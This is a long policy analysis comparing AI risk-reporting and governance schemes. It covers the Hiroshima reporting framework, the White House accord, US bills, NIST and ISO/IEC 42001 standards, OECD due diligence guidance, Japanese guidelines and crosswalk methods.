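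The accord, as ANI quotes it, does not mention the Hiroshima process, the EU code, any international technical standard or state law. Omitting international schemes fits the administration's general position. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. Kratsios also attended the December meeting with the companies. But filing a Hiroshima report does not place a company under a global regulator, so a company can take part in both the accord and the Hiroshima process without contradicting that position.

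The accord does not specify technical standards. The signatories will instead write their own "minimum internal standards", which may differ between companies and may never become public. An auditor who checks a company against a published standard can tell readers which requirements it met. Under the accord, if Google's auditor reported no failures and Meta's reported three, the reason might be that Meta had set itself harder requirements.

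Signing the accord does not excuse a company from any of its duties under state law in California, New York or Illinois. These states can accept a federal document in place of their own incident rules, but the accord would not qualify because it has no incident-reporting requirements.

### Confidential reporting to the federal government

The accord is one of several voluntary arrangements between AI companies and the federal government, none of which produces much that the public can read. An executive order of 2 June 2026 allows companies to give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government cannot use this access to approve or block a release.

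The detailed framework for the reviews was still unpublished in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process. They had a good argument for publishing the procedure, even if the test results have to stay secret. Unless the procedure is public, outsiders can't tell whether every company gives the agencies the same access or what happens when an agency finds a serious problem.

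The task force also plans to have Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, build a channel for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. This gives the accord some official follow-up, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

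The new channel could duplicate state incident notices or replace some of them. California could accept it in place of its own notices under its equivalence clause if the federal government published strict enough guidance. An informal channel without written standards would only give companies another recipient to report to.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed binding alternatives to the accord. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating frontier models, and let the government stop dangerous ones.

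| Proposal | Who is behind it | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The proposals would change what companies have to show the government, and when. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would presumably have to submit its evidence before release and wait for a decision. Signatories to the EU code also send a model report before release, but they do not need the AI Office's approval to go ahead.

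The SAFE AI Act draft proposes having evaluators work inside companies, where they could read test logs directly instead of relying on the company's summary. That would be a stronger check than any written report, but customers and researchers would benefit only if the evaluators published something. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability would give companies a reason to find faults early, but it could also make their lawyers more cautious about describing those faults in public.

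The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive on safety. Without federal standards to meet, companies would still largely use their own thresholds, as they do under the state laws. A regulator that can evaluate models and block dangerous ones could at least challenge a threshold that seemed too high.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois could keep its audits if federal law required less, and a developer might have to deal with a federal regulator as well as three states. Companies would save work only where a state accepted the federal requirements in place of its own. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress enacted it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, after Illinois's audit duty takes effect.

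### Whether one federal disclosure standard is still possible

Other Republicans have tried to restrict state AI laws without first creating a federal replacement. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans had put in a large budget bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner then introduced a bill for a moratorium, according to Common Dreams.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, including laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the Constitution. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was then to open a proceeding on whether the commission should adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models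 that would override conflicting state laws. Trump also told White House advisers to draft legislation with a similar purpose.

The order did not create the standard, and a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The commission would need authority from Congress. Its powers mainly concern communications, so a rule for AI developers would probably be challenged in court. Legislation would be more secure, but the three proposals that Transformer describes would leave stronger state laws in place.

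A single standard could replace three similar sets of filings for companies, but its effect on everyone else would depend on what it required. If it required only confidential reports to a federal agency, customers would lose access to the safety frameworks that the states make developers publish. Unverified Hiroshima reports would then be a more important source of public information.

The administration's steps since June 2026 have relied on voluntary cooperation, and none of the accord's deadlines leads to a disclosure standard. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, but it has 120 days from that meeting to decide how the government should handle AI, so it could still propose a federal standard by about 12 February 2027.

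## Risk management standards and due diligence guidance

The White House accord lets each signatory write its own minimum standards, although several published ones already exist. A risk management standard sets out how an organisation should manage risk, for example by naming the person who approves each release. Under a reporting scheme such as the Hiroshima framework, the organisation tells others what it does. A company can follow a standard without reporting what it does, and vice versa.

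Citing a standard can make a company's report easier to interpret, though how much it helps depends on the standard. "We assess AI risks regularly" means little alone, but if the company names the standard it follows, a reader can look up what the assessment should involve.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions with 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result to achieve.

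| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it could harm | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for those risks | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed and how to respond to each risk | 13 |

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer questions about loans. Under "map", the bank would consider who will use the chatbot and how a wrong answer could hurt them. It should then know enough to decide initially whether to go ahead. Under "measure", it would test how often the answers are wrong, and under "manage", it would decide what to do about the errors. "Govern" applies throughout and covers who makes these decisions.

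NIST does not set an acceptable error rate. It also does not intend the framework as a checklist, and organisations may apply all 72 subcategories or only a few. "We use the NIST framework" is therefore a weak claim unless the company names the parts it applies. The company should also name the version, because NIST is revising the 2023 text.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, sets objectives and assesses risks. It then audits the system internally, and its managers review the results and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard's requirements, which is not possible with NIST's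 framework.

The EU is developing its own standards for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to its Q&A *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*.

Following one of these standards can bring a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first standards in 2026, five years after the two bodies set up a joint committee for the work. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed a published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

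An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide this benefit. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it requested a separate standard focused on legal compliance. The European standards concern high-risk systems, so they do not replace the EU code of practice for general-purpose models.

Each European standard listed in the Official Journal will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company that follows the standard can see which legal duties the presumption of conformity covers. No Hiroshima document has a comparable legal role.

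### The OECD's search for a common process

The OECD's 2023 working paper *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* found that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent process. In outline, an organisation defines the scope of its work, assesses the risks, treats them and governs the whole process.

This similarity makes it easier to move information between frameworks, but it does not make them equally strict. For example, two companies can both assess a risk, one by testing for a month and the other by filling in a one-page form.

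The OECD later produced its own advice for companies, the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. It released the guidance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to a notice from AusNCP, the Australian body that handles complaints about multinational companies (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). The OECD reports that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

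Due diligence here means looking for harm that a company might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business relationships, and then dealing with it. The OECD sets out six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
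6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, when appropriate.

The guidance applies to more organisations than the Hiroshima framework does. Besides companies that develop or use AI, it covers those that supply data, chips, computing power or money. It also discusses in more detail how companies should deal with their suppliers. For example, if a developer learns that a contractor's staff suffer psychological harm from labelling violent images, the OECD suggests using contract terms and the prospect of future orders to press for changes, and ending the relationship only as a last resort. The Hiroshima questionnaire mentions data labelling only in a question about how a company provides information about its training data.

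In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, calls the OECD's guidance useful but regrets that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The OECD included examples of high-risk uses but avoided tying the guidance to a fixed set of risks, so that the text would not become outdated.

Saeri and colleagues found that even companies in industries that experts considered "extremely vulnerable" to a particular AI risk usually did not acknowledge that risk in public. This is a reason to give companies at least a starting list of risks. A fixed list would age quickly, so the OECD could update it online.

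### How the guidance relates to Hiroshima reports

The OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the reporting framework as aligned with the due diligence guidance. Organisations can tick a box in the Hiroshima questionnaire to report that they use the guidance. The guidance, in turn, has tables that match its steps to provisions in the Hiroshima code, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and other documents. The OECD warns that these tables are "not an equivalency framework".

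The closest link is at step 5, where companies should publish information about their due diligence, including how they carry out voluntary commitments. A Hiroshima report can provide some of this information. The OECD also recommends that companies publish the significant harms or risks they have found, how they responded and the outcome, but a company can complete the Hiroshima questionnaire without including these details.

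Some of the OECD's matches are loose. For example, it matches step 1, on policies and management systems, with the Hiroshima code's seventh item, which concerns watermarks and similar techniques. A company that assumed every match was close could waste time on irrelevant evidence.

The largest gap is at step 6, remedy, for which the OECD's table lists no provision from the Hiroshima code, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. If the bank's AI system wrongly rejected hundreds of loan applications, the bank could describe in its Hiroshima report how it found and corrected the fault. A remedy would also mean reconsidering the rejected applications, and perhaps compensating people who lost a house purchase because of the error.

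### Complaints to National Contact Points

The guidance is based on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies. Following them is voluntary, but governments run National Contact Points that handle complaints about companies. According to the OECD, any person or organisation can bring a case to the contact point in a country where the company operates or is based, wherever in the world the conduct happened.

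The contact point helps the two sides reach an agreement, for example through mediation. It must issue a final statement and can make recommendations. It is not a court, and the process depends on consent.

A complaint has to concern the Guidelines, so breaking the Hiroshima code is not enough to justify one. But a Hiroshima report could be useful evidence. Suppose a delivery company reports that a person reviews every suspension of a courier by its AI system, and a trade union has evidence that nobody does. The union could complain about the treatment of the couriers and submit the report to show what the company had claimed. The contact point could use the AI guidance to judge whether the company had looked for such problems.

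If the final statement confirmed the union's account, the OECD would have outside evidence that the company's conduct did not match its report, which is one of the grounds for removing the company from the brand page. But the two procedures are not automatically linked, and a case that ends in a mediated agreement may produce no finding on who was right.

### A crosswalk for one practice

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework with those of another. Assigning responsibility for risk is a good practice to test a crosswalk on, because every framework discussed here covers it. NIST warns that risk management is less effective when responsibilities and chains of command are unclear.

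| Document | Provision | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Govern 2.1 | "Roles and responsibilities and lines of communication" for AI risks "are documented and are clear to individuals and teams" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause 5.3 (heading) | "Roles, responsibilities and authorities" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex B.3.2 (heading) | "AI roles and responsibilities" |
| Hiroshima version 2.0 | Question 21.A | "which roles or bodies have final accountability for AI risk-related decisions" |
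| Hiroshima version 2.0 | Opening question | "Your role in the AI system lifecycle" |

The ISO headings come from a crosswalk by NIST that uses the final draft of the standard. It pairs both headings with Govern 2.1.

Question 21.A matches the NIST and ISO provisions. For example, a company's policy might say that the head of safety advises on each release, the chief executive decides, and a board committee reviews the decision. Staff can learn their duties from this policy, an ISO auditor can check it, and the company can summarise it for the OECD.

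The requirements differ slightly even here. NIST wants staff throughout the organisation to know who is responsible, but a company could correctly tell the OECD that its chief executive decides even if its engineers do not know whom to call about a dangerous test result. The OECD asks companies to distinguish those who advise from those who decide, which Govern 2.1 does not mention.

The opening question matches only in wording, because "role" there means the organisation's place in the supply chain, such as model developer or deployer. A bank that ticks "deployer" does not say who inside the bank is responsible for its chatbot.

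Searching for similar words can also miss a real match. NIST pairs the ISO/IEC 42001 heading "Allocating responsibilities" with risks from suppliers and other third parties, although its wording suggests a different practice. The heading's nearest Hiroshima counterpart is a tick box for companies whose cybersecurity duties "are delegated contractually to model or infrastructure providers".

The OECD's own use of "deploy" can also mislead. In the due diligence guidance, deploying a system means making it available to others, while in the Hiroshima questionnaire a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A developer that copied "we deploy AI systems" from one document to the other would change its meaning.

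Published crosswalks also contain errors. NIST labels B.3.2 "Management review inputs" in one row, but uses the same number for AI roles and responsibilities elsewhere in the table. Anyone relying on a crosswalk for compliance should check the original standard, which ISO sells.

### What certification proves about a Hiroshima answer

A certificate can support some Hiroshima answers much better than others. The table assumes that a company holds a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

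| Answer in the Hiroshima report | Support from the certificate |
|---|---|
| A named executive is accountable for AI risk | Good, because the standard covers roles and authorities |
| Managers regularly review the company's AI risk process | Good, because the standard covers management reviews |
| The company red-teams every model before release | Limited, because an auditor may see records for only some models |
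| The latest model cannot help with serious cyberattacks | None, because the audit covers the management system |

Even where a certificate offers good support, that support depends on the certificate's scope, because the organisation decides which activities its management system covers. If a company certifies only the division that sells a customer service chatbot, the certificate does not cover the laboratory that trains its most capable models. The auditor also does not have to read the company's Hiroshima report.

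It is hard to tell from the reports which companies hold certificates, because the OECD asks which standards an organisation uses but not whether it is certified. A single tick box covers all ISO/IEC standards, and its examples include both the AI standard and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. A company with an AI management certificate therefore ticks the same box as one certified only for information security, or one that used a few ideas from either standard.

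Companies can fix this in the text fields by naming the standard, the certifier, the activities covered and the expiry date. A customer could then ask the certifier to confirm the claim.

### One set of controls, many reports

Companies benefit if the same work meets all these expectations. In its July 2026 post on the OECD website, Salesforce argued that divergent rules are a main obstacle to responsible AI adoption, and that companies need a common framework and language. Salesforce has an interest in the outcome because it contributed to version 2.0 and sells AI agents to businesses, so simpler rules would lower its costs.

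The argument for a common framework is that companies can reuse controls, which are the rules and safeguards they apply in their work. For example, a company might require a person to approve any refund above $500 that an AI agent proposes. It can set up this control once, keep one log of the approvals, and use them for both an ISO audit and a Hiroshima report.

The crosswalk above supports this argument for the assignment of responsibility. Researchers outside industry have taken a similar approach. CSET's *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, an April 2026 guide from a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 1,200 resources and links its practical steps to a single harmonised framework. The guide is meant to help organisations implement good practices, but it does not test whether they can reuse the results in their reports.

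The first-round reports that Bogen and colleagues studied were vague even though large developers already had documented practices to draw on. The main obstacle for these developers was probably reluctance to disclose details, which a shared set of controls would not change. If a company's controls do not cover a particular risk, every report that reuses them may also leave it out.

Reporting may in turn improve the controls. UDLAP, a Mexican university, says in a summary of the first round that participants reported clearer internal responsibilities and a stronger risk culture. This is plausible, because staff who have to write down who is accountable may find that no one has been given the responsibility. But the participants were assessing themselves, and they had chosen to take part.

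Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting as a precedent for a common framework. Companies reported in inconsistent formats until an international task force issued recommendations in 2017, which later became part of mandatory standards. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Unlike the UK rule, the Hiroshima framework does not legally require companies to report.

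## Japan, partner countries and countries outside the process

Japan does not legally require companies to file Hiroshima reports either, but its government recommends doing so in two official guidelines. This lets the government use the international scheme in domestic policy without writing a separate questionnaire for Japanese companies.

### Where Japanese policy refers to Hiroshima

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025 and mostly concerns what the government should do. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, describes companies' obligations as limited, though they have to cooperate. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* notes that the Act also avoids direct penalties.

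One of the Act's principles is that Japan should help lead the writing of international AI norms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Act does not name the Hiroshima code. Article 13 only requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, so officials had to decide which norms to cite.

The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters issued in December 2025, refers to the Hiroshima process mainly in its footnotes. One footnote gives the Hiroshima code as an example of the norms that businesses, including overseas ones, should use. Another suggests managing AI risks by using the Hiroshima reporting framework and a management system based on a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. It adds that companies can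 expect to gain value and a competitive advantage if they publicise this work.

The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, are more direct but also non-binding. Under the guidelines, every business involved with AI "should act in accordance with" the broad Hiroshima principles. The ministries only encourage developers of advanced AI to consult the detailed code of conduct. Developers that follow the code "are expected to participate" in reporting.

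| Official text | Legal force | Hiroshima code | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Law without direct penalties | Not named | Not named |
| Guideline under Article 13, December 2025 | Voluntary | An example of the norms to use | One way to manage AI risks |
| AI Guidelines for Business, March 2026 | Voluntary | Reproduced for developers | Expected from developers that follow the code |

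Government purchasing could give companies a stronger reason to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that supportive governments consider how a meaningful report could count in a company's favour when they buy AI. Since May 2025, Japan has had a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI that calls for a chief AI officer to oversee use and risks. The two ministries say the officials who wrote it took the business guidelines into account, so the Hiroshima code may influence purchases indirectly.

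However, neither the ministries' description of the purchasing guideline nor the December guideline promises suppliers any advantage for filing a report. If two companies bid to supply a chatbot to a tax office and only one has filed, neither text instructs officials to prefer the one that filed.

### Why so many Japanese companies reported

Nine of the first 24 Hiroshima reports came from Japan, but domestic policy can explain only part of this because most of the policy measures came too late. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists seven of the nine companies as having already pledged to report when the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. The ministries added the passage on reporting to the business guidelines in a March revision, summarised by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The AI Promotion Act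 became law in June, and the December guideline came after all nine reports were public.

The first version of the business guidelines, from April 2024, took the Hiroshima process into account, so large companies probably knew about it. But Japan's leading technology companies more likely made their early pledges because Japan had started the process and they wanted to support it. French reports also jumped during France's G7 presidency, so in both countries the government's involvement seems to have mattered more than any rule.

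All nine Japanese companies either pledged to use version 2.0 or had filed under it by the end of November 2026.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also helps companies write their reports. Its June 2026 guide explains the purpose of each question and how to approach an answer, using common practices from earlier reports. But the ministry based the guide on version 1, which the OECD had just replaced, and it warns readers about the difference. To see how others answered the new questions on AI agents, a company has to read the second-round reports itself.

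During its 2025 G7 presidency, Canada published a toolkit that applies the Hiroshima code to small companies that use AI. The toolkit, which the Japanese guide summarises, identifies three of the code's actions as especially hard for these companies: assessing risks, monitoring systems after release, and working with technical standards. It suggests buying from vendors whose products meet AI standards, which a small company can do without filing a report.

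### The Friends Group and its partners

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process. Nordot (2024) reported that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted to take the lead on global rules for generative AI through a framework of like-minded nations.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had 57 countries and one region as members in October 2025, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). It had 66 members by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

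A separate Partners Community includes companies, international organisations and civil society groups. It grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 38 members in March 2026. The web page *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists OpenAI, Google, IBM, SaferAI and the World Bank among the partners. CAIDP, which trains AI policy specialists and advises governments, is also a partner.

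Membership in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is voluntary and requires little. At their March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, the members announced an action plan, which lists projects that members and partners offered to carry out (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The Japanese telecommunications company NTT will share lessons from governing AI across nearly 1,000 group companies, and SaferAI offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks. Anthropic's entry only describes material the company already publishes, including its Hiroshima report.

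The plan contains no request for governments to accept Hiroshima reports under their own rules. Singapore and Japan are comparing the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries. This may be the plan's most useful project for companies, since those in the region could use the comparison to see which of their existing practices are relevant to both.

### Supporting governments whose companies could not file

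A government can belong to the Friends Group even if its country does not meet the OECD's conditions for reporting. Bogen and colleagues identified 13 such countries in the first round: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They were unsure about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the EU's adherence to the OECD's Recommendation on AI might make organisations there eligible.

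Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches at the Tokyo meeting, and Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to lead workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework. Yet companies in all three countries were among those excluded from filing. Brazil attended only as an observer, but its companies can file because it adheres to the OECD recommendation.

The rule also excluded G42 in Abu Dhabi, although the company has published a safety framework. Readers could compare that framework with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but those two companies also submitted Hiroshima reports, which G42 could not do.

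Version 2.0 does not appear to have removed this barrier. The changes the OECD announced at the launch concerned the size and role of organisations, not their location. Its rules for the pilot still required organisations to be based in an eligible jurisdiction. According to the OECD, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI discussed wider participation in February 2026, but that could mean more small companies from the same countries.

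Governments of excluded countries can make their companies eligible by adhering to the OECD recommendation. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, which would also make their companies eligible. The number of excluded countries may have changed since the first round, because the Friends Group has gained eight members since October 2025.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Organisations based in China cannot file Hiroshima reports because China meets none of the OECD's three conditions. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* does not list China among the group's members as of May 2025, so opening the framework to every Friends Group country would still exclude Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

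A Chinese company's subsidiary in an eligible country such as Singapore might qualify, because the OECD's rules do not define "based". But a report on the subsidiary's own practices might reveal little about how the parent company trained and tested its model.

Chinese developers instead report to their own government. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The authorities publish the names of registered services, but not the full assessments. The rules cover some Hiroshima topics, such as discrimination and privacy, and require companies to prevent content that the state considers a political threat. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, which is the subject of the Hiroshima code's seventh action.

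In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The subjects covered include red teaming, data security and transparency. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are also among the Seoul signatories.

These arrangements overlap with the Hiroshima code, but they don't give foreign customers a set of answers to compare with OpenAI's report. The gap also affects companies that can file a Hiroshima report. If a French start-up downloads a Chinese model and builds a medical chatbot with it, the start-up can describe its own tests in its report, but it cannot refer readers to a Hiroshima report by the model's developer. It may also have no contract with the developer assigning responsibility for security.

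### What the United Nations bodies do

China does take part in AI discussions at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses.

The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which must not prescribe policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. In the dialogue, governments and other participants discuss subjects such as safety, transparency and how different countries' rules can work together. The UN scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

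Neither body has a formal process for receiving company reports. Companies do not have to submit them, and the General Assembly did not ask the panel to check whether developers keep their promises. The panel's experts could still use Hiroshima reports, which are public, for example to cite the number of organisations that say they assess the risks of AI agents. They would need other sources on Chinese developers.

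### A small group or a wider one

The G7 finished the code about five months after the Hiroshima summit, helped by the small number of governments that had to agree. Democracies can refer to human rights and the rule of law in a shared text without first agreeing with China on what those terms require. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes the wider framework as the first such policy package agreed by the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment.

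The reporting framework opened 21 months after the summit, so speed is a weaker argument for it. "Like-minded" is a loose description of the Friends Group, whose members include one-party states such as Vietnam and Laos. Governments can easily support principles when support carries no duties, so the group's growth does not prove that its members agree on how to regulate AI.

The main objection to a G7-led scheme is that it leaves out important countries and companies. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting organisations from every Friends Group country, and mention significant AI development in Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Nigeria. Admitting these organisations would improve the scheme with little extra work, because the OECD makes only basic checks on each report.

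Admitting Chinese developers would be harder, partly for political reasons and partly because journalists and former employees in China have less freedom to expose a false report. The OECD could end up displaying the logos of companies whose claims outsiders have little chance of checking. But people around the world already use these companies' models, and even an unverified report would give them specific claims to test.

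CAIDP welcomed the company reports but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments cannot provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. Wider membership would not resolve this objection. CAIDP urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, but Japan has so far chosen guidelines, so a Japanese company can stop reporting without breaking any law.

The OECD's questionnaire is public, so developers outside the eligible countries, such as DeepSeek or G42, could publish their answers on their own websites without waiting for the OECD to change its rules. They would not appear on the OECD's list, but customers could still compare their answers with those of listed companies.

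## How the overlaps can be mapped

A map of which rules call for the same information would make it easier to compare a company's Hiroshima answers with its other documents. It could also save the company from writing the same account twice. However, similar rules are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Four ways to draw a map

The quickest method is to sort documents by level and purpose. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft report, "Decoding AI Governance", that arranges policy documents in a stack by how abstract they are. The stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The draft also sorts documents by theme, such as safety or accountability, and traces how some documents, called "hooks", build on more basic ones, called "anchors". The Hiroshima reporting framework can be an anchor for other documents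 about managing risk, or a hook when someone connects it to the EU's transparency duties.

Sorting documents into layers can keep a company from trying to replace one document with another that serves a different purpose, but it can't show whether two documents on the same layer have the same requirements. Experts who discussed the draft in April 2026 also warned that a layer may not work in practice as intended, and that the word "anchor" would lose its value if it covered too many documents.

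*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches a set of controls to the EU AI Act and NIST's framework by the purpose of each control, rather than matching them to the Act article by article. A company could use this map to choose controls, but not to show that it complies with the law.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) maps the overlaps in more detail. It uses 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could disclose about a foundation model (a large model that others can build on), and tags every transparency requirement in six government policies that matches an indicator.

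| Policy | Resources used to build the model | The model itself | Distribution and use | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2023 White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 US executive order on AI | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

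The six policies together covered just 43 of the indicators, and 12 of those appeared only in the EU AI Act. The paper gives an average of ten matches per policy, but the totals in its table average nearly 14.

A shared list saves a lot of work as the number of policies grows. Comparing ten policies with one another takes 45 comparisons, while comparing each with the list takes ten. The drawback is that the list limits what researchers can find. Bommasani and colleagues noticed several requirements that matched none of their indicators, including a Canadian requirement to keep a database of incidents. A tag also shows only that a requirement exists, so two policies can share a tag while requiring very different amounts of detail.

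Comparing texts side by side shows differences in wording that tagging loses. For example, a "testing" tag would hide the fact that California requires a summary of a developer's risk assessments and their results, while the OECD asks mainly about methods. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, compared the documentation rules in eight frameworks side by side in 2024.

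Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and argues that ordinary crosswalks obscure three differences: the documents' legal force, what they govern and what they mean by risk. For example, software that screens job applicants will usually count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. An employer following NIST's framework would measure the risk in its own setting and might find it small. A crosswalk that only matched the two documents' sections on risk could lead the employer to think its own measurement determined whether the software was high-risk under the Act.

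The slowest method is to record the legal character and direction of each link, as Fabiano does in a paper from August 2026. Checking the links from both sides revealed six wrong article references and three wrong legal descriptions. Someone who starts from a questionnaire can easily miss such mistakes because the article number looks plausible, but someone who starts from the article may notice that it concerns a different subject.

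Researchers can record some links with little interpretation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, notes whether the operative text of one document explicitly refers to another. The project uses AI to extract some of its data, and two researchers check any record where the AI's confidence is low.

Other links need a short legal description. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the European Commission can now limit AI Act requirements where a sector's own law offers equivalent or higher protection. A map should show this as an arrow from the sector's law to the AI Act, because companies must still follow the sector's law.

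Some links are also temporary. Bommasani and colleagues quote the 2023 White House commitments as lasting until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. A map that recorded only shared topics would omit this condition, so readers would have no reason to ask whether state laws have already replaced some of the commitments.

### The mechanisms side by side

The table compares the main ways companies report on AI risks or submit to outside checks. It leaves out NIST's framework, the OECD's due diligence guidance and Japan's guidelines, which give advice but have no reporting form of their own. It also leaves out the New Delhi promises, which do not involve a safety report.

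| Mechanism | Legal force | Who reports | Subject | Recipient | Frequency | Publicity | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Organisations in eligible countries | Mostly company-wide practices | OECD | At least every 12 months | Full text | None on accuracy | Removal from the brand page |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Company procedures and each model | AI Office | Before release, then updates | At most a summary | AI Office can evaluate models | Orders; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
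| California, SB 53 | Law | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, each new model, internal use | Public; state for internal use | At release; normally every three months for internal use | Framework and model reports | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
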